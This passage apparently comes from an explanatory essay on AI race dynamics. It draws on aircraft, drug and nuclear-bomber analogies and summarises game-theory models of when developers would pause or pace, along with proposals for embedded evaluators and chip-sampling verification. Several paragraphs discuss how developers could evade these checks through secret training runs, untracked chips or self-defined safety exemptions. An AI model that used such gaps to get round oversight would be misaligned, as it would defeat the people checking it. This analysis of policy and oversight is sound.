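This case is the best documented example of competition contributing to a disaster in a product whose buyers care about safety. But Airbus faced the same competition and put new engines on its own jet without a comparable failure. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion, but the threat of such losses deters risk-taking only if managers recognise the danger in time.

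### Medicines and approval before sale

Drug companies race too, because the first effective drug for a disease often keeps much of the market. But they cannot win by skipping safety trials, since no regulator would let them sell the drug. In the United States, only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. Because every company must get approval before selling a drug, a company can save little time by testing less.

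In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law had not required the company to test the medicine for safety. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

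Drug approval does not catch every safety problem. Merck's painkiller Vioxx was approved in May 1999, five months after a rival's similar drug, Celebrex. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, when a longer trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then. Regulators can also rush to meet deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before an official deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons.

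Requiring approval also delays useful drugs, and patients who die waiting are harder to count than those a bad drug kills. Drug regulation therefore shows that a government can stop companies from cutting back on tests to compete, but it doesn't show how much testing is worth the delay.

### Nuclear bombers in the air

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union competed with no regulator above them. The United States feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept about a dozen in the air at all times, loaded with hydrogen bombs. This made it more certain that the country could retaliate, but it also made accidents more likely.

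In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1966 another bomber collided with a refuelling plane over Spain, and two of its bombs scattered plutonium over farmland. A third crash contaminated the ice near a base in Greenland in January 1968, and the United States then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on alert.

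Fear of the Soviet Union led the US government to accept a danger to its own citizens and to allied countries. It kept the bombers flying for seven years after the first of these crashes. By 1968 it had about 1,000 land-based missiles and 41 missile submarines that could retaliate without the bombers, so it gave up little by stopping. The accidents gave it a reason to stop, but it stopped only once it had a safer way to deter the Soviet Union.

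Secrecy made it harder to learn from these crashes. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980, but the public learned important details of some of them only decades later. None caused a nuclear explosion, thanks to safety devices and, in North Carolina, a lot of luck.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

The cases differ in how visible the harm is, who bears it, whether an outsider has to approve the activity, and how many accidents there are to learn from.

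| Case | Visible harm | Who bears the cost | Outside approval | Accidents to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Often hidden until a crisis | Owners, then insurance funds and taxpayers | For the bank, not for each loan | Many failures |
| Emissions tests | Almost invisible | People who breathe the air | For the station, with occasional audits | Few that anyone can trace |
| Aircraft | Obvious after a crash | Passengers, manufacturer, airline and insurers | Yes, partly delegated to the manufacturer | Many, investigated publicly |
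| Medicines | Obvious if fast, hidden if slow | Patients and manufacturer | Yes | Many trials and reports |
| Nuclear bombers | Often secret | Crews and people nearby | None above the state | Some, often kept secret |
| Frontier AI | Obvious for everyday faults, hidden for rare disasters | Developer up to what it owns, then the public | No general requirement in the United States | A few, from models that are soon replaced |

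In everyday use, AI is most like aviation, because customers notice faults and can leave. For rare disasters, it is more like banking, where the owners' losses are limited, and emissions testing, where people other than the customer suffer most of the harm. Military AI is like the bomber flights in that it is secret and has no regulator above the state.

Competition seems to have done the least damage in aviation and medicines, which have both outside approval and a long record of accidents to learn from. Because the two occur together, the comparison cannot show which matters more. AI developers would find it hard to build up a similarly useful accident record. An aircraft model flies for decades, so investigators can correct a fault in thousands of planes. Most of Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, comes from models less than six months old, and a lesson about one model may not apply to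 its successor.

Outside approval is easier to copy, but its value depends on how independent the inspectors are. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators, as Anthropic does with Accenture, is much like a New York motorist choosing a garage. If several evaluators compete for such contracts, some may be tempted to win them by being lenient. Governments could reduce the temptation by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. This need not slow developers down, so a government worried about foreign rivals would have less reason to refuse it than to refuse a limit on speed.

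## Would restraint by one party be matched by the others?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this "would be better for the world", but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant what they said, their companies are in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it were confident that the other had paused. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and work out how much the companies would need to see of each other's activities and how much they would need to trust each other.

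### When both companies can see a stop at once

In the model, two companies develop AI at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. A company's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. While either company is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is, so a second company close behind doesn't increase it. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and both keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

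Suppose that another month of development permanently raises a company's profits by 2 per cent, while a month of development by its rival lowers them by 1.5 per cent. Each company gains by continuing as long as the chance of disaster that month is below 2 per cent. But if both continue, each gains only about 0.5 per cent, so they would do best to stop together when the monthly chance of disaster reached 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the level at which they would stop when competing.

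Competition takes the companies no further than 2 per cent, because a company whose rival had stopped would lose by continuing beyond that point. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so it gives up no ground. With more companies, the last one still developing would stop, the one before it would expect this and stop too, and so on back to the first. If profits follow a different pattern, one company may stop earlier and the other somewhat later, but neither goes past the point where a company level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to advance no further. The company that stops last always goes at least as far as a developer without competition would.

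This result depends on companies stopping permanently. If they could start again, as they can after a six-week delay, the threat of a restart could keep a race going past the limit. The same threat could also persuade both companies to stop earlier, since each would know that breaking the truce would restart the race.

The result also changes if AI that companies have already built stays dangerous. A company then compares its gain from another month of development with the permanent increase in danger divided by the sum of its discount rate and the existing danger. Suppose it discounts future profits by 0.5 per cent a month, existing AI carries a monthly danger of 0.5 per cent, and another month of development would add 0.02 percentage points. The cost is 0.02 ÷ 1, or 2 per cent of the company's value, which cancels a 2 per cent gain. If the existing danger were 1.5 per cent, the same increase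 would cost only 1 per cent because the company would have less of a future to lose, so it would carry on.

### When news of a stop arrives late

A company that stops without its rival noticing loses ground every day, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing. In the main numerical example, if one unit of time is a year, a company's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year and its rival's lowers them at 25 per cent. Future profits are discounted at 10 per cent a year, and continued development has a 63 per cent chance of causing a disaster within a year. The formulas then give these values:

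| What happens | Value to the company that stops first, or to each if they act together, in years of current profits |
|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10 |
| One stops and the other notices after a year on average | 4.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| One stops and the other never notices | 0.7 |

In this example, a company does better by stopping first than by racing if its rival notices that it has stopped within 15 years on average. With a longer delay, both companies may race until disaster because neither gains by stopping alone, although both could still stop if each expected the other to. The limit is shorter for more impatient companies, falling from 15 years to 3 at a discount rate of 50 per cent a year.

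When news travels faster than this, the companies always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, because the second gains a small advantage before it learns that the other has stopped. They therefore overshoot the point where they would have stopped if news were instant. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average overshoot is small when detection is fast, and that halving an already short delay roughly halves the upper limit on that average.

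### How much trust is enough

So far, each company has known that the other would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is not of this kind. If news takes two years on average in the same example, the results are:

| Trust | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race until disaster |
| 9–17% | They both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
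| Above 17% | They can both stop at once, and two sensible companies are less likely to race for ever the more trust there is |

With low trust, a company that stops will probably lose ground without benefit. With intermediate trust, a company will stop on an agreed date if it expects the other to do the same, but it won't go first. With high trust, going first is worth the risk. As trust rises further, the chance that two sensible companies never stop falls quickly. That chance is at most a quarter if the odds that the rival is sensible are twice the odds at which going first becomes worthwhile, and at most a ninth if they are three times as high.

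The boundaries are so low because racing is almost worthless in this example, so even a small chance of being matched justifies risking restraint. When the race is less dangerous, restraint requires more trust that others will match it. The boundaries rise to 58 and 70 per cent if the danger is about 14 per cent a year, a company's own development raises its profits by 12 per cent, a rival's development lowers them by 10 per cent, and news takes 6.7 years to arrive.

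Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. In the main example, with a trust level of about 8 per cent, the companies can stop on an agreed date if detection takes more than 2.3 years. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. Stopping becomes worthwhile again if it takes less than about seven months.

Each company is tempted to let the agreed date pass and stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. When news is slow, a disaster may well happen before that confirmation arrives, so the company keeps to the date. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less risky, so both companies wait and neither stops. When news is very fast, a company can risk stopping first because a sensible rival will soon follow. In this example, the range of speeds at which neither company stops disappears once trust is above about 12 per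 cent, so better inspection is a risk only between parties that hardly trust each other. The United States and China may be closer to that description than OpenAI and Anthropic are.

### Slowing down until safety catches up

Most pacing proposals ask developers to slow down, not to stop permanently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the same two economists, examines when companies would slow down voluntarily. In its model, each of two companies can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing what researchers and institutions know how to handle, rises at a steady rate, but more slowly than AI developed at full speed. There is no danger while the leading company's AI is below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits, even during a pause.

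When companies pace themselves, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may move some distance above the threshold, then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once they are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance together as fast as safety does. The leader gives up its lead voluntarily because a disaster would end its own profits too.

Suppose that a year of full-speed development adds 40 per cent to a company's own profits and takes 30 per cent from its rival's, and that safety advances half as fast as AI can. If both companies race, each advances half a year further every year than it would by pacing, which adds 0.5 × (40 − 30) = 5 per cent to its profits. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 40 = 20 per cent. When the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold, these two figures are also the boundaries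 between three outcomes:

| Yearly danger above the safety threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Companies race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| 5–20% | Companies may race or pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 20% | Pacing is possible, and racing regardless of the rival no longer makes sense |

If the danger is 10 per cent and future profits are discounted at 15 per cent a year, pacing is worth 10 years of current profits to each company and racing is worth 6.7. But a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced three-quarters as fast as AI can, the boundaries would fall to 2.5 and 10 per cent. Stafford and colleagues reach a less encouraging result, that a modest safety improvement could persuade states to take more risk.

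Companies can wait too long to pause. In this example, if they are already so far above the threshold that a pause would have to last more than about 3.2 years, both do better by continuing to race, because they would lose too much by pausing and would still be exposed to danger in the meantime.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a company that trains a model in private can build up a lead before anyone sees it. With a danger of 6 per cent, pacing holds under the formulas only if capabilities stay hidden for less than about eight months, during which a cheat could gain the equivalent of four months of full-speed work. With a danger of 10 per cent, the limit is more than three years, and above 20 per cent pacing holds however long capabilities stay hidden. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten this period.

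The hardest condition to meet outside the model may be that the companies agree about the danger. If Anthropic put the risk at 10 per cent a year and OpenAI put it at 3, OpenAI would see no reason to slow down, even if it could clearly see Anthropic doing so. The model also assumes that there are only two companies, that both know exactly where the safety threshold is, and that safety research continues at the same rate whether or not anyone funds it.

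### What people have proposed and promised

A proposal is more likely to produce restraint if it limits speed, binds every competitor and lets others see quickly whether a developer is complying. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The statement did not itself limit speed, bind competitors or make compliance visible, but it showed companies that many of their rivals' staff were worried too. That information can matter in an assurance game, where each party is willing to hold back if it expects the others to do the same.

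In his September essay, Amodei proposed that developers give embedded evaluators ongoing access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal the problems that matter now, but that an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk.

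Only the promise about evaluators took effect immediately. Evaluators don't slow a company down, but they could report cheating early, which both models require. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk welcomed the essay, and OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators. This is the clearest example so far of one company copying another's restraint, but the promise was also among the easiest to copy, because keeping it barely slows a company down. Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. The limits on progress went no further that autumn, partly because antitrust law might forbid companies to agree on them.

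In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. Amodei partly meets this objection in his next essay by asking Congress for a law.

That essay, published on 30 November, sets out Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. The speed limit is a waiting period. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

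A waiting period matters more as development speeds up. Suppose that each new model makes work on its successor 50 per cent faster, so successors take 6 months, then 4, then 2.7 and so on. Without a wait, seven would arrive within 17 months. If all work on the next model stopped for 14 days after each one, only four would arrive in that time. A 60-day wait would reduce the number to three, and a 90-day wait to two. The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models during the wait.

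Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, so the 14-day rule has a large loophole that outsiders cannot check. The same problem could weaken a law unless evaluators could see how developers use their models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, is concerned that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

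An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Two 90-day waits add up to half a year, the shorter of Amodei's estimates of the American lead. He would protect that lead with export controls, but an agreement with China would protect it more directly.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more companies than Anthropic's promises but commits them to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to September 2026 reports by NDTV Profit and the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. An audit could help companies trust each other if rivals learned the results quickly, but a yearly report to a company's own board would do little to build that trust.

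The United States and China have agreed on still less. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported that month that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either government can develop AI.

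| Step | Limits speed? | Whom does it bind? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | No | Nobody | It asks for tools that would make checking possible |
| Embedded evaluators, September | No | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Partly, because access is incomplete |
| White House Accord, September | No | Six companies, voluntarily | Through auditors |
| US–China channel and dialogue, September | No | Two governments, but only to communicate | Each government decides what to report |
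| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Slightly | Anthropic | Not independently |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Yes | Frontier developers in the United States | Yes, if evaluators get full access |

Even within the United States, only the proposed law meets all three conditions, and Congress had not passed it by early December. The voluntary steps provide little evidence of whether rivals would match a costly slowdown. Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better test, but the company did not disclose it until late October, so rivals had little time to respond by early December. In Gan's model, two rivals would slow down somewhat if a third cut its research drastically, but a small cut could make them speed up.

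### Checking how states use their chips

Washington is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators work inside OpenAI, or Beijing to let Americans work inside DeepSeek. Inspectors might be able to check the chips instead, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of the training that produced each snapshot, and governments would track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large training run.

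Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Frequent sampling would also shorten the delay before a rival learned of a breach, and that delay matters most in the models by Fudenberg and Koh. But sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. The American case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers suggests that many advanced chips could be missing from an inventory.

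The main objection is that computing power is an increasingly poor measure of danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and a fixed limit would no longer catch it. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more ordinary users under inspection.

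Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to verify this way. It restricts how a developer uses a finished model, and a chip running the model for AI research looks much like one running it for a customer. Telling the two uses apart would probably require access to the developer's records, which governments would be reluctant to give a rival.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that cannot agree on inspection might still restrain each other through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run and bomb the data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this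 threat to stop states from trying, and so to prevent a race, whereas Katzke and Futerman count the possibility of such attacks among a race's dangers.

Sabotage changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described at the start. Being reckless while the other side is careful is worth 4, and mutual care is worth 3. If recklessness is worth only 1 when the rival destroys the project, care has the higher expected payoff once the chance of destruction is above one-third. The threat of sabotage can work without a treaty or trust, but it requires a rival that can find the project in time, has the means to stop it and would accept the risk of retaliation.

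The main objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and a project aimed at dominance may look like a commercial one until very late. A state that waited for certainty might act too late to stop the project, but attacking on suspicion could start a war between nuclear powers over a commercial product. Even a 2 per cent yearly chance of a false alarm means about a 33 per cent chance of at least one over 20 years. Good inspection would make false alarms rarer, but a state that feared sabotage would have a reason to hide its data centres from inspectors.
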